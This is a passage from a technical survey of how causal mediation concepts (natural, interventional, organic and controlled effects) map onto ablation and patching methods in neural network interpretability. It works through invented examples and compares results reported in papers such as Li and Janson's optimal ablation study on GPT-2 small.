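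The investigator may draw the mediator's value from any distribution. If all the weight is on one value, the result is the controlled direct effect at that value. The investigator can also use the distribution the mediator has without the treatment. Didelez and colleagues mention placebo trials as a rare case where an experiment holds a mediator's distribution fixed. Every patient gets a tablet, so the belief in being treated arises in the same way in both groups, unless side effects reveal who has the real drug.

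VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins (2014) built a pair of effects on the second option, and Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, describes their version as the most widely adopted. In a network, let G be the component's output on a clean prompt drawn at random, and G' its output on a counterfactual prompt drawn at random. Then, averaging over prompts and draws,

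Interventional direct effect = average of Y(x, G') − Y(x', G')

Interventional indirect effect = average of Y(x, G) − Y(x, G')

These are the formulas for the natural direct effect and the total indirect effect, with random draws replacing the prompt's own values M(x) and M(x'). In medical studies, the draws usually come from patients who were similar before treatment, for example in age and sex. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the definition of a natural effect starts from an individual, while the definition of an interventional effect starts from a group of people with shared characteristics.

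The change made estimation easier. The obstacle to estimating natural effects is a variable that responds to the treatment and affects both the mediator and the outcome. An investigator can still estimate interventional effects when such a variable exists, provided they have measured it and there is no other confounding.

Natural and interventional effects differ in the earlier knee replacement example, although its gene is present before treatment. If patients had the operation but kept their no-surgery walking speeds, their average quality of life would be 6, while the estimate from group averages was 5. Suppose each operated patient instead got a walking speed drawn at random from the unoperated group. Carriers of the gene would score 4 at any speed, and the others would score 8 or 4 with equal chance. The overall average would be 5, so the estimate from group averages is correct for the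 interventional effect, though it was wrong for the natural effect.

For a network researcher, the practical attraction of random draws is not easier estimation but that they require no matched counterfactual for each prompt.

### An average of controlled direct effects

For a single draw m, the interventional direct effect compares Y(x, m) with Y(x', m), and the difference is the controlled direct effect at m. Averaging over draws gives

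Interventional direct effect = sum over m of p(m) × controlled direct effect at m

where p(m) is the probability of drawing m. Miles credits this reading to van der Laan and Petersen (2008).

For the invented head with the metric Y(x, m) = 4x + m + x·m², the controlled direct effect is 4 + m². Suppose the replacement is equally likely to be 1, the head's value on the counterfactual prompt, or 3, its value on the clean prompt. The controlled direct effects are then 5 and 13, which average 9, compared with 8 when the head is held at its mean of 2. The average drop is 5 on the clean prompt, as before, and −1 on the counterfactual prompt. These drops differ by 6, which equals the total effect (15) minus the average controlled direct effect (9). The relation between drops and direct effects that held for a constant replacement therefore also holds for random draws.

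This 9 is a standardized direct effect as Didelez and colleagues define it. The version by VanderWeele and colleagues draws the replacement only from counterfactual prompts. With a single prompt pair, every such draw is 1, so the effect is 5, the same as the natural direct effect.

Using the same draw in both runs of a comparison reduces the variance of the difference. For this head, the difference is then 5 or 13, with a mean of 9 and a variance of 16. With separate draws it can be 3, 5, 13 or 15, with the same mean but a variance of 26.

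### What a resample drop measures

The interventional indirect effect compares two runs that both contain random draws. Resample ablation compares a random draw with the ordinary run, where the component has the value M(x) that belongs to the prompt. Write R for the replacement, drawn from whatever reference set the researcher uses:

Resample drop = average of Y(x) − Y(x, R)

Replacing M(x) with R changes two things at once. The value no longer belongs to the prompt, and it may come from a different distribution. To separate these changes, add and subtract a run in which the component gets G, a random draw from the clean prompts:

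Resample drop = average of [Y(x) − Y(x, G)] + average of [Y(x, G) − Y(x, R)]

The first term is the drop caused by a mismatch between component and prompt. The second is the effect of drawing from a different distribution, which is the interventional indirect effect if R comes from the counterfactual prompts and zero if R comes from the same clean prompts as G. A researcher who shuffles a head's outputs among the task prompts therefore measures no interventional indirect effect, even if the total drop is large.

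Another invented head illustrates the mismatch. Half the clean prompts have the answer "Mary" and half have "John", and we score each prompt by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other. The head adds 2 to the logit of whichever name it carries, and the rest of the model contributes 2 to the score. In an ordinary run the head carries the correct name, so the score is 4. If we replace the head's output with one from a random clean prompt, it carries the correct name half the time, which gives a score of 4, and the wrong name half the time, which gives 0, so the average is 2. If we draw the replacement from prompts about unrelated people, the head supports neither name and the score is again 2.

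| Head and source of replacements | Ordinary run | Draws from clean prompts | Replacement draws | Drop from mismatch | Drop from new distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head, counterfactual prompt | 16 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| First head, both prompts equally | 16 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Name head, clean prompts | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Name head, unrelated names | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first head has no mismatch because there is only one clean prompt to draw from. In its second row, half the draws restore the head's ordinary value, which halves the drop.

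In the last row, the interventional indirect effect is zero, even though paired patching would lower the score by 2 on every prompt, giving every pair a natural indirect effect of 2. This head only carries the right name for each prompt, and random draws destroy the match between name and prompt in both runs that the interventional effect compares.

Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, express such differences as covariances. The mismatch term has the same form. If the metric on prompt x changes by w(x) for each unit of the component's output, then

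Drop from mismatch = covariance of M(x) and w(x)

For the name head, "Mary" counts as +1 and "John" as −1. The slope w(x) is +2 on prompts with the answer "Mary" and −2 on the others, so the covariance is 2. The covariance is positive when a component tends to produce high values on prompts where high values raise the score. If it is negative, shuffling the component's outputs improves the model's average score.

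Circuit researchers may care more about the mismatch term than the interventional effect, since they often want to know whether a head passes on prompt-specific information. They can measure both by resampling twice, once from the clean prompts and once from the counterfactual ones. The first drop is the mismatch term, and the second drop minus the first is the interventional indirect effect.

The way a dataset is built can also make the interventional effect disappear. If an indirect object dataset contains both versions of every swapped-name pair, the counterfactual prompts are the same set of sentences as the clean prompts. G and G' then have the same distribution, so the interventional indirect effect is zero for every head. Restricting the clean prompts to those with the answer "Mary" would fix this. The effect for the name head would then be 4, because the clean draws would all carry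 "Mary" and the counterfactual draws would all carry "John".

### A closer match in the mediation literature

Lok (2016) proposed an indirect effect whose baseline is an ordinary treated patient. Only the comparison uses a random draw, which comes from the mediator's distribution without treatment. Yu and colleagues call this the organic indirect effect. Resample ablation with replacements from counterfactual prompts has the same form:

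Organic indirect effect = average of Y(x) − Y(x, G')

Organic direct effect = average of Y(x, G') − Y(x')

The two effects add up exactly to the total effect, because the run with the random draw cancels out of the sum. The effects defined by VanderWeele and colleagues instead add up to the average of Y(x, G) − Y(x', G'), which can be quite different from the total effect.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with data from Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that offered families in poor neighbourhoods vouchers to move somewhere less poor. The outcome was a mental health score, and the mediators were neighbourhood poverty and the number of moves. They estimated a total effect of 0.084, while the interventional direct and indirect effects added up to 0.002. They call the estimates purely illustrative because they lacked access to the restricted data used in earlier analyses. Still, a gap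 this large means at least one interventional effect was far from its natural counterpart.

### An indirect effect without mediation

The name head has an indirect effect on every pair, but the interventional effect does not capture it. Miles raises the opposite objection, that the interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when there is no effect through the mediator for any individual.

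Miles proposes two tests for a measure of mediation. First, the measure should be zero if no individual has an indirect effect. Second, if all individual indirect effects have the same sign, the measure shouldn't have the opposite sign. Natural indirect effects pass both tests. The portion eliminated fails the first, as we saw with the head that outputs 3 on every prompt, and interventional indirect effects fail both.

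A small example with two equally common types of prompt shows how the first failure arises:

| Prompt type | Component on the clean prompt | Component on the counterfactual prompt | What the component does to the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | nothing |
| B | 1 | 1 | adds its value |

On type A, the component changes when the prompt changes, but the output doesn't depend on the component. On type B, the output depends on the component, but the component never changes. Patching in the counterfactual value has no effect on either type, so every individual indirect effect is zero.

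The values can also be drawn at random. A draw from the clean prompts is always 1. A draw from the counterfactual prompts is 0 or 1 with equal chance, because half of them are type A. On type B, switching from clean draws to counterfactual draws lowers the metric from 1 to ½ on average. On type A, the switch doesn't change the metric. The interventional indirect effect is the average of ½ and 0, which is ¼.

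The random draw puts a response from a type A prompt into a type B run, where the output depends on it. On average, the change of prompt moves the component by ½, and each one-unit change in the component moves the metric by ½. The interventional effect is the product of these averages, whereas the natural effect multiplies the two numbers for each prompt and then averages the products, which gives zero. Yu and colleagues show that, for a component with two possible values, the difference between the two effects is the covariance between how much the prompt moves the component and how much the component moves the output.

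Resample ablation with counterfactual replacements also gives ¼ here. The component always outputs 1 on clean prompts, so there is no mismatch, and the whole drop comes from the change in distribution. But if the component always outputs 0 on type B, every counterfactual draw is 0, the value the component already has on type B. The resample drop is then zero, while the interventional effect is still ¼. Whether a resample drop has this defect therefore depends on the component's usual values as well as on how it responds.

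Adding one more prompt type can produce the second failure, a wrong sign. Suppose that on half the prompts the component falls from 1 to 0 when the prompt becomes clean, but the output doesn't depend on it. On another 40% the component is constant, and the output changes one-for-one with it. On the remaining 10% the component rises from 0 to 1, and the output again changes one-for-one with it. The natural indirect effect is +0.1. The component's average change is −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4 and the output's average sensitivity to it is 0.5, so the interventional effect is −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2.

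### How serious is the objection?

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen argued in 2017 that such cases would arise only in "extremely unusual settings". For an interventional effect to appear without any natural indirect effects, none of the people whose mediator responds to the treatment can have an outcome that depends on the mediator. Miles replies that ruling out this separation has to be an explicit assumption. Ruling it out also doesn't guarantee the right sign. The example with three prompt types has an overlap of 10% and still gives a negative result.

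Yu and colleagues add that complete separation is only the extreme case. Any correlation between the two effects creates a gap, and in their simulations the natural and interventional effects sometimes had opposite signs even though the equations were simple. They also cite a review by Sarvet and colleagues of 16 applied studies that estimated interventional effects. The interpretations in all 16 blurred the difference between interventional and natural effects.

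It's not clear how common such correlations are in language models. A head may respond to several features of a prompt, and later layers may use its output only in some contexts, so some correlation seems likely when the reference set contains many kinds of text. There should be less correlation in a narrow set built from one task.

Another reply is to keep the interventional effect but stop treating it as mediation. Miles accepts that the effect is useful as a comparison of two policies. In a study of two HIV drug combinations, the possible mediator was how regularly patients took their pills. Miles explains that a true interventional indirect effect of 0.0014 on treatment failure would mean that, if every patient received the first combination, the risk of failure would be 0.14 percentage points higher with the adherence distribution typical of that combination than with the one typical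 of the other. This wouldn't establish that adherence mediates the effect for any patient.

A similar reading works for research on inequality, where a policymaker may want to know what would happen if a disadvantaged group had the same distribution of schooling, for example, as an advantaged one. It is also reasonable for resample ablation. The result predicts how the model would perform if a component received values typical of some other set of prompts, regardless of what its values would have been on the matched counterfactuals.

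Drawing from narrower groups can also help. If the researcher draws each prompt's replacement only from prompts of the same type, the spurious ¼ disappears. Miles warns that this works for characteristics fixed before the treatment, but not in general for variables that respond to it. Even when nobody has an indirect effect, one version that groups patients by such a variable can lie anywhere between −½ and ½. For a network, this suggests grouping by features that the two prompts of a pair share, such as the template, and being careful about grouping by activations in earlier layers.

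The problem disappears if the treatment and the mediator don't interact and the usual assumptions about confounding hold. Miles proves that the natural indirect effect, the interventional indirect effect and the portion eliminated are then equal. In most of the settings where Miles shows that the interventional effect passes the tests, ordinary data would also identify the natural effect, so the interventional effect has little advantage. It has even less in networks, where a researcher with matched prompts can always compute the natural effect.

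### Díaz's alternative: changing what a path receives

Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, draws a random value for the treatment rather than the mediator. The idea comes from audit studies of discrimination, in which researchers send employers CVs with randomly assigned names. The names change what an employer learns about an applicant's race, for example, while the applicant's actual race plays no part. Similarly, Díaz lets one causal path respond to a randomly drawn treatment while other paths respond to the real one.

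In a network, the real treatment could be a coin flip that decides whether the prompt is clean or counterfactual. A second coin flip supplies a false label. The researcher measures how strongly the metric still follows the real label when some paths receive the false one.

For the first invented head, the metric is 16 for a clean prompt and 1 for a counterfactual one, a difference of 15. Now the head follows the real label while the rest of the model follows the false one. If the real label is "clean", the head outputs 3 and the metric is 16 or 3, depending on the false label, for an average of 9.5. If it is "counterfactual", the head outputs 1 and the metric is 6 or 1, for an average of 3.5. The averages differ by 6, so the head accounts for 6 of the original 15 and the direct route for the other 9.

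The 6 is the average of the noising result, 10, and the denoising result, 2. The 9 is the average of the controlled direct effects at the head's two natural values. (Díaz's covariance version divides all these numbers by four, because the covariance of a fair coin flip with an outcome is a quarter of the difference between the two averages.)

This measure passes Miles's first test. In the example with types A and B, the false label only switches a component between its own two values on the same pair, which never changes the output. Díaz proves that the corresponding measures for people are also zero when no mechanism operates along the path. Those measures require extra random draws that imitate some of the paths, which a network researcher doesn't need. However, the method again requires a matched counterfactual for every prompt.

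### Causal scrubbing: drawing from equivalent prompts

Chan and colleagues developed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test hypotheses about what a network's components compute. A hypothesis specifies which features of the prompt matter to each component, and therefore which prompts are interchangeable for that component. The researcher replaces the component's output with its value on a random prompt that is interchangeable with the original. If the component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the researcher can draw from the whole dataset. The method applies the same rule to the component's own inputs, working back to the prompt, so a single scrubbed run may combine activations from many prompts. The hypothesis passes if the model still performs about as well on average.

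Suppose we test three hypotheses about the name head:

- **It passes on the right name.** The replacements come from prompts with the same answer, so the head still carries the right name. The score stays at 4.
- **It passes on only the position of the repeated name.** The replacements come from prompts where the repeated name is in the same place. If these are equally likely to have either answer, the head carries the wrong name half the time and the score falls to 2.
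- **It is irrelevant.** The replacements come from all the clean prompts, and the score again falls to 2.

Only the first hypothesis passes. All the replacements come from the task's own prompts, so the drop measures mismatch within the groups and contains no interventional indirect effect. A small drop supports the claim that the head's output matters only through the stated feature, at least on this dataset. The drop doesn't measure how much of the prompt's effect passes through the head.

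The groups play the same role as the shared characteristics in a medical study. Putting the whole dataset in one group gives ordinary resample ablation. If every prompt has its own group, the replacement is always the component's own value, so a hypothesis that treats no two prompts as interchangeable always passes and explains nothing. A coarse hypothesis can also pass for the wrong reason, if mismatches raise the score on some prompts and lower it on others by the same amount. Checking the scores prompt by prompt would reveal this.

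### Random masks and worst cases

Researchers can also choose at random how much of a component to remove. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces. They train the pieces so that only a few are needed for any given input, and so that removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged. An earlier method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, tested this with randomly chosen partial ablations. The new method mainly differs in that it searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

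The first invented head shows how the two tests differ, although it is a component and not a piece of a weight matrix. If we multiply its output on the clean prompt by a random number r between 0 and 1, the metric becomes 4 + 3r + 9r², which averages 8.5, a drop of 7.5. The worst case is r = 0, with a drop of 12. With many pieces, a harmful combination may be so rare that it hardly affects a random average, but a search can still find it.

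An interventional effect requires a replacement value drawn independently of the prompt, at least within a group. A random mask of this kind doesn't meet that requirement, because it inserts r times the head's own output, which still depends on the prompt unless r is zero.

### When a random draw is nearly zero

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* uses both random draws and zeros as replacements, and trains the network to bring the two closer together. The network represents each human-readable concept, such as "left turn", by a vector. Training pushes the vector's length towards one when the concept is present and towards zero when it is absent, leaving the direction free to encode how the concept appears. The part of the network that produces the output has no bias terms, so a zero vector adds nothing to the output however much attention it receives.

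A second model learns the distribution of each concept's vector, given the input and whether the concept is present. During training, the researchers take an absent concept, draw a vector as if the concept were present, and penalise any change in the output. They describe this contrast as a single-input version of the interventional indirect effect. Other parts of the training measure each concept's effect against a baseline of zero.

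Replacing a present concept with a draw from its "absent" distribution would be a resample ablation. If training succeeds, nearly all of that distribution lies close to zero, so the result should be nearly the same as zero ablation, which is not the case for an ordinary attention head.

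## How far the schemes disagree on the same model

Zero, mean, random and paired replacements can produce very different scores for the same component. The schemes may estimate different quantities, a replacement may put later layers in a state that never occurred in training, or the code may ablate something other than the intended component. Experiments that vary the replacement while holding the model and task constant help distinguish these explanations.

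### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson compare the usual schemes with their own, optimal ablation. Like zero and mean ablation, it holds the component at the same constant in every run, but it uses the constant that does the least harm. They measure harm by the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' output probabilities, which is zero when those probabilities are identical. The loss gap is the average of this divergence over the task's prompts. No formula gives the best constant, so they start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

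They want to know how well the model could have done the task without the component. A replacement that depends on the prompt might leave some of the component's information in place, so they require one that is independent of the prompt. Among such replacements, the best constant always has the smallest loss gap, and the proof is short. Write g(m) for the loss gap when the component is held at m in every run. A scheme that draws m at random, with the same probabilities p(m) for every prompt, has the loss gap

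sum over m of p(m) × g(m)

This is a weighted average of the values of g, so it can't be lower than g's smallest value, which is reached at the best constant. Zero and mean ablation put all the weight on one inserted value, while resample ablation spreads it over the component's outputs on other prompts. The proof doesn't cover paired patching, because the inserted value there depends on the prompt.

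The invented head from the earlier sections shows how large the differences can be. The metric is Y(x, m) = 4x + m + x·m², and the head outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the counterfactual prompt. Since the metric is a single number, squared error can replace KL divergence.

| Replacement | Squared error, clean prompt | Squared error, counterfactual prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 144 | 1 | 72.5 |
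| Value from the other prompt | 100 | 4 | 52 |
| Random draw of 1 or 3 | 50 | 2 | 26 |
| Mean, 2 | 36 | 1 | 18.5 |
| Best constant, about 2.96 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

The best constant is close to 3, the head's value on the clean prompt, because later layers amplify the head on that prompt, so a wrong value causes a larger error there.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the harm from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the current prompt. Spoofing is the false information discussed under mean ablation, but it also covers values that conflict with the information in other components and so put the model in a state that no training example produced.

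A classifier with two possible inputs illustrates the difference. It relies on one component to tell the inputs apart. If that component's information disappeared and the rest of the model handled its absence sensibly, the classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

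Every prompt-independent replacement deletes all of the component's information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the optimal gap to spoofing. The optimal gap may still include some spoofing, since there may be no value that later layers treat as neutral.

### Six replacements on the indirect object task

Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs one at a time on the indirect object task. For paired patching, they replaced the component's value with its value on the same sentence with random, unrelated names.

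| Replacement | Mean loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with paired patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean over task prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Paired value | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

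Of all the schemes, zero ablation gives the ranking of components that agrees least with paired patching. Zero ablation removes everything a component writes, including whatever is the same on all task prompts, while paired patching keeps most of that shared part. The two rankings therefore differ partly because the methods estimate different quantities.

For the median component, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the paired gap, but the mean optimal gap is 12% of the mean paired gap (0.0035 against 0.0296). This could happen if the two schemes give similar gaps for most components and very different gaps for a few. Those few are probably the components that carry names, where the paired value supplies a wrong name and the optimal constant doesn't have to.

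Resampling is also at a disadvantage in this experiment because the task's sentences vary in length and structure, so a random prompt often has a different kind of word at a given position. Li and Janson padded short prompts to make the lengths match, but a head's output at a name could still be replaced by its output at a verb. Paired patching avoids this by keeping the template. Some of the gap between 0.0559 and 0.0296 therefore reflects mismatched grammar rather than the choice between a random and a matched prompt itself.

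### Is the optimal gap a mediation effect?

The optimal gap compares the ablated and intact model on the same prompt, so it belongs with the component's total effects. The best constant need not be a value that the component takes on any prompt. Holding the component at this constant on both the clean and the counterfactual prompt would give a controlled direct effect. For the invented head, that effect is 4 + 2.96², or about 12.8, out of a total effect of 15. The difference, called the portion eliminated, is about 2.2, while the total indirect effect is 10.

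A measure of mediation should be zero for a component that has the same output on every task prompt. The optimal gap meets this requirement, because the best constant is then that output, but zero ablation does not. A positive optimal gap therefore means that the component's output varies across the task and that the model uses the variation.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a head with an optimal gap of zero can still have a nonzero total indirect effect. Suppose the metric were 4x + x·m², so that the head mattered only on the clean prompt. Holding the head at 3 would reproduce both ordinary runs exactly, so the optimal gap would be zero. But copying the counterfactual value of 1 into the clean run would lower the metric from 13 to 5, a total indirect effect of 8. Under Li and Janson's account, that drop would count as spoofing, because the head's output can be replaced with a constant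 without harm. In mediation theory, the same drop is the part of the prompt's effect that passes through the head.

The optimal gap is therefore best read as measuring how much the task depends on variation in the component. The gap also depends on the mix of prompts, since a set with more counterfactual prompts would move the best constant for the original invented head towards 1.

### The off-distribution objection

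A common objection to ablation is that it puts the model in states that never occurred in training, so a fall in performance might reflect how later layers handle an unfamiliar input, regardless of what the component normally contributes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* acknowledges that this objection applies to its zero ablations and mentions mean or resample ablation as a check it did not run.

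Li and Janson trace the objection to research on input features, such as the pixels of an image. One remedy in that research is to sample the replacement from the values the feature could plausibly take given all the others. This would achieve little inside a network, where the parts almost determine one another, so the replacement would be close to the original value.

Li and Janson hold that an unfamiliar combination matters only if later layers respond to it as though it carried different information. A familiar combination can also do harm if the information it carries is false. Another remedy is to train the model with dropout, so that later layers learn to treat a zero as a missing component. Li and Janson point out that this produces a different model and encourages it to spread each computation over many components, which makes it harder to interpret.

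Researchers can test how much of the damage from an ablation would follow from any disturbance of the same size. Kousar and Zia (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Mean ablation shifts a block's output by the difference between the mean and the ordinary value. As a control, they shuffled the entries of this shift before applying it, which keeps its size and location but destroys its relation to what the block computed.

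In the smallest MambaVision model, mean ablation of a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled shift lowered it by almost the same amount. Pooled over the 12 blocks, the two differed by 0.016 points (90% interval −0.016 to 0.044). In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, mean ablation lowered accuracy significantly more than the shuffled shift in five of 12 layers, by up to 4.2 points, and significantly less in two others. At the first layer, shuffling lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and mean ablation by 1.4, perhaps because shuffling moved large values into entries that are normally small. The shuffled shift is therefore not a neutral control either, but the results indicate that the off-distribution objection applies much more strongly to some models than to others.

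Kousar and Zia also compared mean with resample ablation in the smallest MambaVision model. The two methods ranked its blocks almost identically (correlation 0.96), but resampling did significantly more damage in seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less in none. They attribute this to how far each method shifts a block's output. If the output has variance σ², replacing it with the mean gives an average squared shift of σ². Replacing it with an independent draw gives 2σ², because the original and the replacement both vary, so the typical shift is √2 times as large. Resampling can therefore do more damage than mean ablation even though it uses values the block really produces, while the mean may be a value it never produces.

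In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) pruned GPT-2 small down to the parts it needs to predict the last letter of acronyms such as CEO. Not counting the embedding matrices, they could remove only about 20% of the model with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33%, keeping two attention heads and all the MLPs, and the model still answered every validation prompt correctly.

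García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the failure of zero ablation to unfamiliar activations in later layers. But zero ablation also removes whatever a head contributes to every acronym. Mean ablation keeps that contribution, because the mean is taken over prompts that are all acronyms. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because setting a head to zero both removes the constant contribution and takes the later layers away from their usual range.

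### Wrong content and missing content

Sometimes two schemes disagree only because they measure different quantities. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers a simplified network in which each component adds a number to a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its values on the two prompts, while deleting it changes the score by its value on the current prompt, so either change can be large when the other is small.

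Khemais uses this to construct cases in which patching any one component flips the answer but deleting any one does not. The smallest case has two components, each contributing 1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, so the score is 2 on A and −1 on B. Copying one component's value from A into the run on B raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5, which flips the answer. Deleting one component on B raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, which does not. Nothing in this network could compensate for a deletion, but a researcher who had only the deletion results might conclude that later layers were compensating.

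Deleting the component on both prompts resolves the conflict. The score falls by 1 on prompt A and rises by 0.5 on prompt B, and these changes differ by 1.5, the same as the effect of the patch. The agreement is exact because the components here don't interact. In real transformers they do, and Khemais tested how much this matters in small models trained on a synthetic task. Across 39 ablations, the larger the measured interaction was, the less well the simplified theory predicted the edited model's behaviour (rank correlation −0.83).

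Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, found a similar disagreement in GPT-2 small. The model completed facts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", and they measured the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. At the last token, they replaced the output of each attention or MLP layer with zeros or with its output on another fact. They chose the other fact from the ten prompts most similar in difficulty and in how strongly each layer contributed to the output.

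The first MLP layer ranked first among the 24 layers under resample ablation, which swaps in the layer's value from another prompt, but only ninth under zero ablation. The mean squared change in the metric was 2.31 times as large under resample ablation as under zero ablation. Swapping in the value from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from first to 95th among the model's predictions.

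Choosing the other prompt more narrowly suggests that the layer passed on more information about the relation than about the subject. When the two prompts had different subjects and different relations (such as "is a citizen of" and "performs"), the swap scored 0.214 on Guo and colleagues' scale. Keeping the relation the same reduced the score to 0.081, while keeping the subject the same reduced it only to 0.172. For attention layer 9, keeping the subject the same reduced the score from 0.067 to 0.014, while keeping the relation the same hardly changed it.

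Li and Janson would regard the extra damage from a swap as spoofing, which makes a component look more important than it is. Guo and colleagues treat it as evidence of what the component carries. The right reading depends on the question. False information about the relation distorts an estimate of how much the model needs the first MLP layer, but a researcher who wants to know what information that layer passes to the rest of the model needs to measure the response to it.

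### Scoring whole circuits

The disagreements can be larger when researchers ablate everything outside a proposed circuit. In the original test of the indirect object circuit, the circuit retained 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues reran that test, changing one detail of the method at a time.

One change Miller and colleagues made was to replace only the connections missing from the circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as connections between components but tested it by replacing whole outputs, so a head's replaced output reached every later component. The scores rose substantially with the new method, even though it also cuts unlisted connections between the circuit's own heads, which might be expected to lower them. When they cut connections only at the token positions that the circuit leaves out, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit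 separated the two names more strongly than the full model did. Some of the missing connections presumably pushed the full model away from the right answer.

Ablating at every token position consistently lowered the score. Resampling also gave lower scores than mean ablation, as noted under mean ablation. That difference was clear for ablations of whole outputs (p = 0.00001) but not statistically significant for ablations of connections. In a small attention-only model that completes Python documentation, however, mean ablation of connections scored significantly better than resampling.

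The same circuit's score also varies widely between prompts, even with the method fixed, so a circuit can match the model on average while being far off on most individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores exceeded 10,000%. Scores this extreme can arise when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, because the score divides by it.

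In networks compiled from known programs, which circuit is correct depends on the replacement value. The connection in the earlier example carries only token positions. Replacing its value with zeros destroys this information, but a value from another prompt preserves it, so the connection belongs to the zero-ablation circuit and not to the resampling one. Conmy and colleagues tested three circuit-finding algorithms that use or approximate resampling, but compared their results with the zero-ablation circuits, and none recovered those circuits fully. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuits for comparison and ran every algorithm on connections, all three scored perfectly. The apparent errors arose because the algorithms and the reference circuits were based on different kinds of ablation.

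Li and Janson found that small circuits had much lower loss with their optimal constants than with other replacements. They searched for the best circuits in GPT-2 small separately for each replacement. At 1,000 connections on the indirect object task, the loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with paired values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. Optimal constants also narrowed the gap between optimised circuits and the one that Wang and colleagues found by hand. With optimal constants, an optimised circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss than the hand-found circuit, while under the other replacements even smaller optimised circuits had 84–85% lower loss.

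Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had made the hand-built circuit look worse than it was. Part of the reason may also be that the search trains the constants together with the circuit, so they can adjust the remaining components to work without the rest of the model. The constants carry no information about the prompt, but the result is closer to a pruned and lightly retrained network than to the original one with parts switched off.

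The baseline for a circuit score also depends on the replacement. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method of the same name for finding the components behind an output, and tests it with both paired values and zeros. On tests of subject-verb agreement, the accuracy measure has a floor of about 0 with paired values and about 0.5 with zeros, because paired values actively support the other answer, while zeros leave the model at chance between the two options. Several gradient-based methods that did well with paired values did much worse with zeros, so a ranking of circuit-finding methods may not hold under a different replacement.

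A high score under zero ablation can also be misleading. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a comparison set of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model retained 69.9% of the model's accuracy with all other heads zeroed, but zeroing only that set lowered accuracy by just 5.6%. The paper's explanation is that other heads can do the same work, or that zeroing the rest removes heads that interfere.

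### When the choice hardly matters

In several larger models, zero and mean ablation lead to much the same conclusion. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits for six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They ablated each circuit on its own task and on the other five, first with zeros and then with means taken over counterfactual prompts. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, the accuracy drops under the two schemes correlated at 0.97. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they found the circuit.

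The main conclusion held under both schemes. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs hurt performance on that task little more than ablating another task's circuit did, whereas neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. The method for finding circuits made a bigger difference than the replacement value. The head-and-MLP circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. Circuits that one of these methods found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

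Two schemes' results can correlate highly and still differ in size. In the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, ablating one set of neuron circuits hurt its own task more than ablating other circuits did, by 19.9 percentage points under zero ablation and 32.2 under mean ablation. Accuracy can also hide disagreements, because it changes only when the model's top answer changes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports that GPT-2 small answered no arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, although the log-probability of the right answer could still fall.

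*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares zero and mean ablation of the five heads most important for school mathematics problems in Llama 3.1 8B. Zero ablation lowered performance on those problems by 40.6, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3. The standard deviations across random subsets of the data were 6.8 and 5.9, both larger than the difference between the schemes. On general tasks, both schemes lowered performance by 1.0.

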